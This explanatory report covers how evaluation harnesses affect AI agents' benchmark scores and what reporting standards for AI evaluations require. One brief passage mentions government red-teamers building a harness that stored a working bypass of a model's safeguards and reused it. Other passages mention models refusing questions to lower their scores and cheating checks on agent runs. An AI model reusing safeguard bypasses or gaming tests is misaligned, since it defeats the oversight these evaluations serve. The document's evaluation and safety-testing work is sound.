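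The researcher resampled the results many times to see how often the commercial tool came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. This suggests that Triframe, METR's scaffold, did better, but the difference is not statistically significant. Four times as many tokens barely changed the result for Claude Code.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a much larger gap for the same model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. The two findings are compatible because the comparisons used different tasks and different simpler scaffolds. METR also points out that Anthropic designed Claude Code for people who check on the work as it proceeds, while the model has nobody to consult in METR's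 tasks.

Sometimes the harness affects token use much more than the score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found gaps of 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses for the same model, and only the largest was statistically distinguishable from zero. But tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also tended to fail in particular ways, whichever model it ran. Attempts with OpenHands-SDK tended to fail at verification or run out of turns, while attempts with OpenCode often got stuck in idle loops until time ran out.

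*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives similar evidence from 642 coding tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model and scaffold shares look small because each attempt either succeeds or fails, so individual outcomes vary a lot. In solve rates, they correspond to standard deviations of at most about 8 percentage points between models and at most about 3 between scaffolds. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

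The choice of scaffold can change how models rank even when its average effect on scores is small. Hardy and colleagues measured the agreement between model rankings under different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, but 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, where they use websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. They also found that a scaffold could change which tasks a model solved without raising its overall score.

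Capable models seem to get similar scores on coding tasks with any scaffold that provides workable tools and enough memory. That would explain why METR's plain loop scored about as well as other scaffolds. The choice of scaffold can affect scores much more when a scaffold lacks something the task requires.

### What the model can remember

ARC-AGI-3 is such a case. A player has to discover each game's rules through trial and error, so losing earlier observations is costly.

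OpenAI reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again. In long games, the harness also cut off the oldest moves to stay within a 175,000-character limit. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes the conversation so far.

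On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on this measure, which takes into account how many moves a player needs. The published scores combine the two changes, so they don't show how much each contributed.

ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from unpublished games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter harness adds OpenAI's two memory features. The table gives the score and the total cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

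| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
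| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between them is largest at low effort and smallest at maximum effort. Extra reasoning raises the score a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% can't rise much further.

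The bottom row is odd because, with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with a little. If "none" means that the model produced no hidden reasoning, then preserving that reasoning can't explain the rise from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses would have to explain it. Switching on one feature at a time could show which difference is responsible.

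The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level, so the higher scores did not come from spending more.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports a similar effect in the company's cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. GPT-5.5 performed better when the harness used compaction to preserve relevant information, so a harness without it would have understated what the model could do. OpenAI recommends compaction to its customers and has an interest in showing that it works, but ARC Prize's results with Astra independently support the general point.

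The token budget can have a comparable effect. The same article cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the best score was only a lower bound.

### A common harness or a tailored one

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) uses the same scaffold for every model it tests on SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says this is "to ensure a fair comparison". The scaffold, Terminus-2, offers only a command line.

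The best argument for giving every model the same instructions, tools and budget is that one model can't then outscore another because engineers built it a better scaffold. Evaluators also don't have to judge whether two tailored scaffolds received equal care. A fixed harness lets them compare this year's models with last year's, whereas a company can change its own product at any time. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize adds that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under minimal conditions.

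The same harness can suit some models better than others. In preliminary measurements, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't call the tools in Epoch AI's common setup, which made their attempts fail. They note that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others. A model that leads under a common harness may therefore lose its lead under another.

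The case for a tailored harness is strongest when a low score would reassure people. For example, a government may want to know whether a model can break into computer networks, and attackers won't limit themselves to a minimal scaffold. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a harness that stored a successful way around the safeguards and applied it to later requests. OpenAI argues that a score doesn't measure a capability if a poor harness prevents the model from using it. Tailored harnesses are also closer to what customers use.

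Someone who tailors a scaffold by adjusting it after every disappointing result gradually fits it to the test, much as reporting the best of 20 prompts fits the prompt to the test. Epoch AI warns of this risk. Developers also have more reason to investigate a harness when their model's score seems too low than when the harness makes the model look good. OpenAI, for example, investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness because Sol's score seemed too low.

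Tuning probably doesn't explain Astra's gain, because the memory features already existed in ChatGPT and Codex, and ARC Prize measured the gain on unpublished games. For any tailored harness, evaluators can check whether its features existed before the test and whether the gain holds on tasks its makers have not seen.

Developers can still tune a model to a common harness. Biderman and colleagues report that people trained models to match the answer format of a popular public leaderboard instead of improving the abilities it was supposed to measure.

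The appropriate harness depends on the claim. OpenAI's article covers the first three rows of this table, and the other two follow from the same reasoning.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What the score can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model A outperforms model B under equal conditions | One harness for both, or a small set chosen in advance | The most that either model can do |
| This system can do this kind of task | The strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build | That its model is better than one tested in a weaker setup |
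| These safeguards withstand an expert attack | The strongest setup a defined attacker could build | That they withstand attackers with more resources |
| Product A serves users better than product B | Each product's own harness, as released | That the model is the reason |
| Models have improved since last year | The same version of one harness for old and new models | How much better products have become |

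In the second row, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a system completes a task without cheating, it can do the task, however much its makers tailored the harness. If it fails, it might have succeeded with a better harness.

Publishing both kinds of score, as ARC Prize does, avoids choosing between them but costs more. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to test its models at least once in Codex, so that the result reflects an interface people use. That makes sense for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. This is harder to justify because, although Codex is open source, METR notes that its developers optimised it for OpenAI's models.

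### Signs of a faulty harness

In an average score, a broken harness looks just like a weak model. The individual attempts usually reveal the difference.

Empty or truncated answers are among the easiest problems to detect. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies. Some companies returned empty replies or cut replies off before the token limit, and others enforced a lower limit than they advertised. Rate limits, which reject requests that arrive too quickly, caused further failures. Evaluators can count the answers that are blank, end mid-sentence or stop exactly at a limit. If an answer repeats itself until it reaches the limit, the cause may instead be the model itself.

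The score also depends on how evaluators count these errors. Epoch AI counted them as failures in this experiment because it wanted to measure the companies' reliability. For its regular benchmark results, it resolves nearly all errors before publishing a score.

Failed tool calls suggest a mismatch between the model and the scaffold. If one model makes far more invalid calls than the others, evaluators should read some of them to see whether it misunderstood the task or just used a format the scaffold doesn't accept. Messages to a nonexistent user are a related sign. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering to save its changes if the user wanted.

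**Correct work that receives no credit** suggests a problem with grading. In METR's comparison, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave agents a different version of the program Node from the one the grader used. When agents rebuilt part of a project with their version, the grader crashed, and 13 attempts received no credit as a result. Neither version was faulty, so testing the scaffold and the grader separately could have missed the problem.

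Identical scores can be as suspicious as low ones. On one hosting company's service, gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model. In ComtradeBench, two unrelated models received the same scores because the scaffold, rather than the models, was doing the tasks.

**A score far from earlier results** is a reason to look for a cause. Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. Before testing a new model, evaluators can check the harness by reproducing a known score for an old one. If they change the harness, they need to rerun some old models. Epoch AI did this in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose significantly.

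METR checked its comparison by reading attempts at tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds. This check could only raise the commercial tools' scores, because it could find unfair failures but not undeserved successes. The tools still had no clear advantage after the corrections, which made that conclusion safer. When a new harness appears to win, evaluators should read its surprising successes just as closely. METR also checked all of its runs for cheating, first with an automated scan and then by hand.

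## What reporting standards for AI evaluations ask for, and how far reports comply

A reader can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a broken harness without knowing how the evaluators ran the test. Since 2025, researchers and government institutes have published several standards, nearly all voluntary, that list what evaluators should report. Some guide people writing a report, and others organise scores that are already public.

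### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

AI companies usually publish a model report, also called a system card, when they release a major model. Many of these reports include tests of whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for describing such tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist covers benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) but not experiments that measure how much a model helps people.

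The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups:

1. **Threat relevance.** Authors explain which capability and threat the test concerns, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. They also print an example question with a response.
2. **Test construction, grading and scoring.** They give the number of questions, the type of question and the scoring method, and explain how they wrote the grading criteria and checked their quality. If people graded the answers, authors describe the graders, the process and how often the graders agreed. If a model did the grading, they name it, describe any changes to it and the process, and state whether they compared its grades with those of people or other models.
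3. **Model elicitation.** They give the exact model version, the safety measures that were active during the test, any changes to the elicitation because of them, and the elicitation techniques in detail.
4. **Model performance.** They report statistics such as the mean or maximum, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under alternative conditions.
5. **Baseline performance.** If they compared the model with people, they describe who the people were, how they recruited them, how they got them to perform well, what they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. Otherwise, they explain why they had no human baseline and offer another comparison.
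6. **Results interpretation.** They connect their conclusions to the evidence, describe what would prove the conclusions wrong, and state whether they registered this in advance. They also predict near-future performance, state how long they had to interpret the results before release, and describe notable disagreements.

No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. A test with one kind of grader and a human baseline has to meet 23.

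The criterion on safety measures matters because a model that refuses dangerous questions gets a low score even if it knows the answers. If someone later finds a way around the refusals, the low score will have given false reassurance. The criterion on time for interpretation has no counterpart in the ODD protocol. McCaslin and colleagues included it because companies often test models under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely.

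STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion with a poor test if it described the test fully. It also aims for less than ODD, which should let a stranger rebuild the model it describes. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed model report may not allow replication, because the model, the scaffold or the questions may be private.

### Keeping the settings attached to the score

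Scores often circulate without any report. For example, the older language model LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The gap came from different evaluation harnesses, but a table with only the two numbers would not reveal this. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, designed a data format that keeps this kind of information with the score. Each record describes one evaluation run in five blocks:

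- **Source:** who ran the evaluation, whether they developed the model, and whether the score comes from a run or from a paper or leaderboard.
- **Model:** its developer and name, and whether the evaluators used a hosted service or ran the model themselves.
- **Configuration:** settings such as the temperature, the number of samples and the text at which the model stops writing.
- **Results:** each metric with its range, its direction and any measure of uncertainty. The direction matters because 0.31 is a good score for toxicity but a poor one for the share of coding tasks solved.
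- **Item-level data:** an optional file with the prompt, the model's answer, the reference answer and the score for each task. For AI agents, it can also contain every tool call.

Few fields are required, so the collection can include old results with incomplete records. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the record shows it as missing, because a filled-in default might be wrong. Contributors can't overwrite a record once the maintainers have accepted it, and corrections remain visible. The collection therefore keeps both LLaMA scores. By May 2026, it contained more than 200,000 results.

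Few policymakers will want to read such records directly. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built an online tool that interprets them. It combines the records with descriptions of benchmarks, which a language model extracts from papers and websites, and calculates four signals:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the record includes the temperature and token limit and, for agents, the harness, plan and limits.
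- **Completeness:** how many of 28 fields contain information, including the benchmark's goals, scoring rules and known limitations.
- **Provenance:** who reported the score, and which risks the benchmark carries.
- **Comparability:** whether scores from different setups or organisations differ by more than 5%.

Readers can choose between two views of the same record. The research view lists the missing settings by name, while the summary view replaces them with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

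The cards also show which part of a benchmark a score refers to. For instance, GPT-5's claimed score of 0.994 on MATH is the accuracy that the company Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller test in the MATH family.

The reproducibility signal doesn't cover random seeds or hardware, so a result can meet it and still be impossible to repeat.

### Government guidance and the EU code

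In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's federal industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest. STREAM's checklist has no criterion for conflicts of interest.

The Canadian guidance asks evaluators to publish the formula or code behind a score, the version and prompt of any model that acts as a judge, or the instructions they gave to human graders. They should also report how far people checked the automated grades, and give a confidence interval for almost every score. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers is not clearly better.

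In the United States, NIST released its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. It took comments until 31 March but does not appear to have published a final version. The guidance is voluntary and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says evaluators should record what they want to measure and how they will use the results, quantify the uncertainty, and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark's scope.

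Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's recommendations to consider publishing item-level results and to release transcripts (full records of what a model did). But it objects that the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and argues that repeated attempts should be a basic requirement. Suppose two agents each solve 70% of 100 tasks. One always fails the same 30 tasks, while the other has a 30% chance of failing any task. Users can avoid giving the first agent tasks it can't do, but they can't predict when the second will fail. Neither the average score nor a single attempt at each task shows this difference.

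A companion report from NIST, AI 800-3, presents statistical models for measuring uncertainty in benchmark scores, with data from 22 language models. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the improvement in what people can do with a system's help, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now have to use for AI. The centre responsible was renamed from CAISI to CAISSI for the same reason.

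The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on NIST's draft in its best practice document of July 2026. The document recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts or grading rules between runs record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers could then tell whether a score came from the first prompt tried or the best of many.

Only the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closely tied to a binding law. Signing the code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which applies whether or not they sign. According to the International Network's summary, the code's appendix on model evaluations requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects what the test was meant to measure rather than a fault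 in the setup. ComtradeBench lacked it when its scaffold did work the models were meant to do. External validity means the result also holds under real-world conditions.

A score alone can't show that a result is reproducible or externally valid. To show reproducibility, evaluators need to record at least the model version, the harness and the parameters. To show external validity, they also need to state which real-world use they had in mind and how closely the test resembles it.

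### Nine items compared

The table shows what authors record under the five voluntary standards. A dash means an item has no entry of its own. The last column is based on the descriptions by Princeton University and Smith, which do not cover every part of NIST's draft.

| Item | STREAM | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards | ISED's guidance | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The threat, and which results would rule it in or out | — | The benchmark's goals and intended uses | Purpose and contexts of use | What the test measures and how evaluators will use the results |
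| System version | Exact version and active safety measures | Developer, name and means of access | A standardised model name | Version | — |
| Scaffold | — | Tools and test environment, for agents | Harness, plan and limits, for agents | System prompts and other settings | — |
| Parameters | Number of runs | Temperature, samples, stopping text | Temperature and token limit | Temperature and other settings | Protocol settings, such as attempts per task |
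| Elicitation | Techniques, in detail | Prompts, in the optional file | Prompt template and reasoning setting | Style of prompting, one attempt or many | Covered as "performance optimization" |
| Grader | Who or what graded, how, and with what agreement | Metric, range and direction | Scoring rule and any judge model's settings | Formula or code, judge's prompt and version, human checks | Scoring settings |
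| Uncertainty | Required, with the number of runs | Optional | Not used when comparing scores | Confidence intervals | Confidence intervals or standard errors |
| Item-level results | One example question and response | Optional file | Only in the underlying records | Synthetic examples if the data are sensitive | Recommended for consideration, along with transcripts |
| Known defects | Quality checks, disagreements over the results | Corrections and retractions | Known limitations and risks | Limitations and sources of error | Limits on what evaluators may claim |

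The standards give the scaffold surprisingly little attention, even though changing it moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 35 points. STREAM has no separate item for the scaffold and covers it under elicitation, so a report could easily omit it. Full item-level results are optional at best, although readers need them to find grading errors or to see whether a model keeps failing the same tasks.

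### Three model reports checked against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM's criteria to assess the reports published between April and June 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers judged each criterion independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They invited the companies to respond before finalising the results.

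The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. The Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including 8 that were fully met. No report even partly met the other seven, which included giving an example question, the full details of elicitation, and the conditions under which the company would accept that its conclusions were wrong. The missing elicitation details are especially serious because without them readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks a dangerous capability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to find it.

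The companies could close some gaps in their reports by copying one another. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory work. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its score, and it was the only one without a human baseline.

The same test shows how the choice of format can change a conclusion. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which models have to identify every correct answer. On this version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers had no way of knowing that o3 might do better than o1 on a harder one.

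Reed and colleagues also added human scores to Gemini's results to show what a baseline contributes. Gemini outperformed experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others. On the virology test, the experts took a harder version than Gemini did, so the comparison favors Gemini. STREAM's criterion that authors describe differences between the human and AI tests is meant for cases like this.

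The three reports came out before STREAM, so their gaps don't show that the companies ignored it. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, while some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to assess. The results may therefore overstate how well the industry reported its tests in 2025, and they can't show whether reports on newer models are better. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that some of their judgements were subjective.

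### Missing settings in 101,843 results

Reuel and colleagues covered far more results in much less depth. They applied Evaluation Cards to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with 101,843 results according to the abstract and 101,955 according to the main text. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and exact metric.

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations without at least one setting needed for a re-run | 96.5% |
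| Combinations without a token limit | 95.6% |
| Combinations without a temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent results without a plan or limits | 100% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with scores from only one party | 98.2% |

Developers' records were less complete than those of independent evaluators. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where the collection had scores from both, the independent evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

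These figures cover only what reached the database, which may be less than evaluators published. If a company states the temperature in a footnote but a contributor copies only the score from a leaderboard, the setting counts as missing. This could also explain part of the gap between developers and independent evaluators, because software can convert evaluation logs into complete records, while scores from company announcements may arrive without any settings.

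The completeness figure needs particular caution. A score of 10.7% corresponds to 3 of the 28 fields, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching benchmark description in the system. About two thirds would therefore have lacked many fields however well their authors had documented them. One of the always-empty fields, on whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, was new in Evaluation Cards, so existing sources were unlikely to cover it.

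Even so, a reader who relies on public collections of scores usually can't find the settings. The practical effect on that reader is much the same whether the evaluator never published them or they were lost before reaching the collection.

Reuel and colleagues also looked at how often organisations disagreed. Among the few pairs of model and benchmark with scores from more than one party, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold. Among groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric, the figure was 51.9% (94 of 181). The second figure is more relevant to replication, because scores on different metrics can't be used to check each other. However, the 181 groups are a small and possibly unusual sample, and some of the disagreements may be ordinary variation between runs, which the threshold doesn't account for.

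### Objections and replies

The most common practical objection to reporting standards is the work they require. Reuel and colleagues largely accept this objection, noting that forms and checklists make evaluators repeat work they have already done for model reports, and that evaluators have rarely adopted them. Evaluation Cards therefore collects published information automatically and accepts incomplete records. Batzner and colleagues provide software that converts the logs of three popular evaluation packages into their format. McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template and argue that a clear list saves time because authors no longer have to work out what is essential. ISED adds that the amount of detail should depend on how risky the system is.

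Automation works well for reporting settings that software already logs, such as temperature. It can't recover why a prompt changed if nobody wrote down the reason, or supply a human baseline that nobody measured. Some of the most useful items will therefore still take a lot of work to report.

Critics also worry about box-ticking, in which authors fill in every field without making the test easier to judge. ISED warns that overly rigid standards can encourage evaluators to game them. Reuel and colleagues respond by showing readers what is missing, without giving grades or pass marks. STREAM has a scoring rubric, but a report earns full credit for a criterion only if it covers most of the listed details.

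A total score can still mislead, because it counts reporting a prediction about future models as much as reporting the exact version of the current one. A company could raise its total by reporting the easy items without describing its elicitation, so readers learn more from the list of unmet criteria than from the total. Some criteria are also harder than others to satisfy with empty phrases. For example, a company that states in advance which result would prove it wrong runs the risk of getting that result.

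The standards deal fairly convincingly with the concern that reports could reveal dangerous detail. Under STREAM, a company can leave sensitive information out of the public report and still meet the criterion if it gives the information to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. ISED allows different amounts of detail for the public, trusted institutions and the developer. Evaluators who can't publish their questions can still describe how they wrote and checked them. Reed and colleagues point out that a company can remove the dangerous parts of an example question, as OpenAI has done before. A single example also reveals too little for future models to learn the test from it.

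The standards say less about **commercial secrecy**. ISED's reasons for withholding information are that it could help attackers or spoil the test, and they don't include business interests. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show why outsiders shouldn't have to rely on a company's word, but not how a company could describe a valuable scaffold without helping its competitors.

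But many of the missing items are not valuable secrets. AI companies routinely publish scores without stating the temperature, token limit or number of runs, though these details reveal very little about how a company built its model.

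## Applying the simulation protocol to an AI evaluation

Researchers can adapt the ODD protocol to document an evaluation so that outsiders can rebuild it. Each of the protocol's seven elements has a counterpart in an AI agent evaluation.

| ODD element | Counterpart in an evaluation | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | The claim, and the results that would count against it | One claim that could turn out to be false, and the results that would make the evaluators give it up |
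| Entities, state variables and scales | Model, scaffold, tools, tasks and grader | The exact version of each, the number of tasks, and everything that changes during an attempt |
| Process overview and scheduling | The agent's loop and its stopping rules | What happens in each turn, in which order, and every way an attempt can end |
| Design concepts | The thinking behind the setup | What the model can see, where chance comes in, whether anything carries over between tasks, and why |
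| Initialization | The state of the environment before each task | Files, software versions, network access, and anything the evaluators removed |
| Input data | Whatever reaches the model from outside during an attempt | Web pages, live services or a simulated user, with saved copies where possible; otherwise "none" |
| Submodels | Prompts and grading code | The full text and code, including how the runner finds the answer and treats errors |

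Parts of this mapping come from published work. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) counts the task specification, the tool interfaces and the initial state of the environment as parts of an agent's input. It also distinguishes between evaluating a system to check that a change hasn't broken it, to rank it against others, and to measure a capability. Under Grimm's guidance, modellers likewise name a general type of purpose, such as prediction or explanation, before the specific one. STREAM already covers which results would rule a capability in or out. The rest of the table, and the pairing of these ideas with ODD elements, are an original proposal, not established practice.

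The first element is easy to fill with vague words. Grimm's guidance gives the example of a model meant to predict a community's "vulnerability to flooding", which could mean drownings, travel delays or property damage. "Coding ability" is just as vague. It could mean that the code passes a set of tests, or that the people who maintain the project would accept it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed code that had passed the automated tests, and would have turned down many of the changes. This result matters to an evaluator who claims that a model can do a maintainer's work, but not to one who claims only that its code passes the tests.

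Grimm's test for state variables (what you would have to save to resume later) works well for the second element. For a coding agent, the state includes the conversation so far, the files, any running programs, the remaining budget, and the model's hidden reasoning if the scaffold passes it from one turn to the next. An evaluator who applied this test to ARC-AGI-3 would have had to find out what happens to the reasoning after each move, which is one of the differences between the two harnesses used to produce Astra's scores.

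Writing down the initial state, the prompt and the grading code together can also expose contradictions. El Filali and Bedar describe tasks that leave out a file path the grading code requires. A model can then do the work correctly but fail because it saved the result in the wrong place, so the score partly measures how well the model guesses the path.

### A record of one published run

Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the Anthropic model scored 79% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists this benchmark among the organisation's internal evaluations, so Epoch AI ran the evaluation itself. The record below draws on the model's page, Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, and the general settings on its benchmarking hub. Italics mark the blanks.

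1. **Purpose and patterns.** In Epoch AI's scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 can fix about 79% of a set of known bugs in public Python projects, as judged by tests. *Results that would count against this claim.*
2. **Entities, state variables and scales.** The model is Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. The scaffold is a simple loop with a command line, a file editor and a tool that applies changes to files. There are 484 tasks. The conversation, the files and the number of tokens used change during an attempt. *Exact model identifier, dates of the run, reasoning effort, version of the benchmark setup, interface used to reach the model, and which 16 of the 500 tasks are missing.*
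3. **Process overview and scheduling.** In each turn, the model takes one action and sees the output, and the scaffold reminds it of its remaining budget. An attempt ends when the model submits its work, or after the first turn in which it exceeds 2 million new tokens or 20 million reread ones. *Time limit for commands, and what happens if the conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once.*
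4. **Design concepts.** The model sees the bug report, the project, its tools and its budget, but not the tests used for grading. Epoch AI chose these tools because they belong to the two leading interfaces for coding models and have changed little over several generations. Chance comes in through the model's default temperature. *The value of that temperature, and the number of attempts per task.*
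5. **Initialization.** Each task starts in a Linux container with the software that version 2.1.0 of SWE-bench specifies. Epoch AI has deleted the project's history after the date of the bug report. *Hardware, and a fingerprint of each container's exact contents.*
6. **Input data.** None, because the container has no network access.
7. **Submodels.** The full prompt is in the public log. The grader runs the project's own tests. For one task, Epoch AI amended the list of tests. *Which task that was, the time limit for tests, and the exact revision of the code.*

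The public log probably contains several of these missing details. Epoch AI runs its evaluations with Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK government that records a run's settings along with every exchange and grade. But readers have to solve a CAPTCHA to see the log, because Epoch AI blocks bots to keep the tasks out of training data, so software that collects scores automatically may miss settings that a person could look up.

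### Could the blanks change the score?

A score of 79% on 484 tasks corresponds to about 382 solved tasks. The missing details range from ones that could barely change this number to ones that could change it a lot.

| Blank | Could it change the score? |
|---|---|
| Results that would count against the claim | No, but it affects what readers can conclude |
| Version of the benchmark setup | Yes, if the run came before the upgrade of 12 February 2026. Epoch AI doesn't expect the three later updates to matter |
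| Reasoning effort | Yes, possibly by many points |
| Model identifier and dates | Yes, if the company changed the model or the service under the same name |
| Interface used to reach the model | Yes, by a few points or more |
| Overlong conversations | Yes, but only in long attempts |
| Time limits for commands and tests | Yes, if slow but correct work counts as a failure |
| Hardware | Yes, mainly if a slow machine runs into the time limits |
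| The 16 missing tasks | With them, the score would lie between 76.4% and 79.6% |
| The amended test list | By 0.2 points at most |
| Value of the default temperature | Probably very little |
| Attempts per task | Not on average, but it changes the margin of error |
| Exact contents of the containers | Probably not, unless someone rebuilt them |
| Exact revision of the code | Yes, because it could hide any of the differences above |

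The version matters because the February upgrade raised scores significantly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 a week before the upgrade. Epoch AI re-ran key models afterwards, and its default graph shows only results from the new version, so the 79% almost certainly comes from that version. A version number beside the score would have removed the doubt. SWE-bench's developers print one beside each score from their own minimal scaffold. In version 2, they changed how models issue commands and stopped setting the temperature to zero, and they warn that scores from versions 1 and 2 may not be comparable.

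The interface is easier to overlook. Model companies often offer several ways to send requests to the same model, and some lack features. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. The Chinese company MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Both figures come from companies that want developers to use their preferred interface, but they are large enough to justify recording which interface an evaluation used.

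The lower figure applies if the model would have failed all 16 missing tasks, and the higher figure applies if it would have solved them all. The lower figure is unlikely because other models had already solved 11 of the 16 in at least one run. Developers also leave out different tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

How much a small difference between scores means depends on the number of attempts per task. If Epoch AI tried each task once, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.6 points. Anthropic's November 2025 model scored 77% on the same benchmark, which is well within that margin. The public logs allow a task-by-task comparison of the two models, which would be more precise.

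Hardware has an uncertain effect on results, but it is easy to report. CAIS documents the machines and resources used to produce its SWE-Bench Pro scores because infrastructure may affect coding tests.

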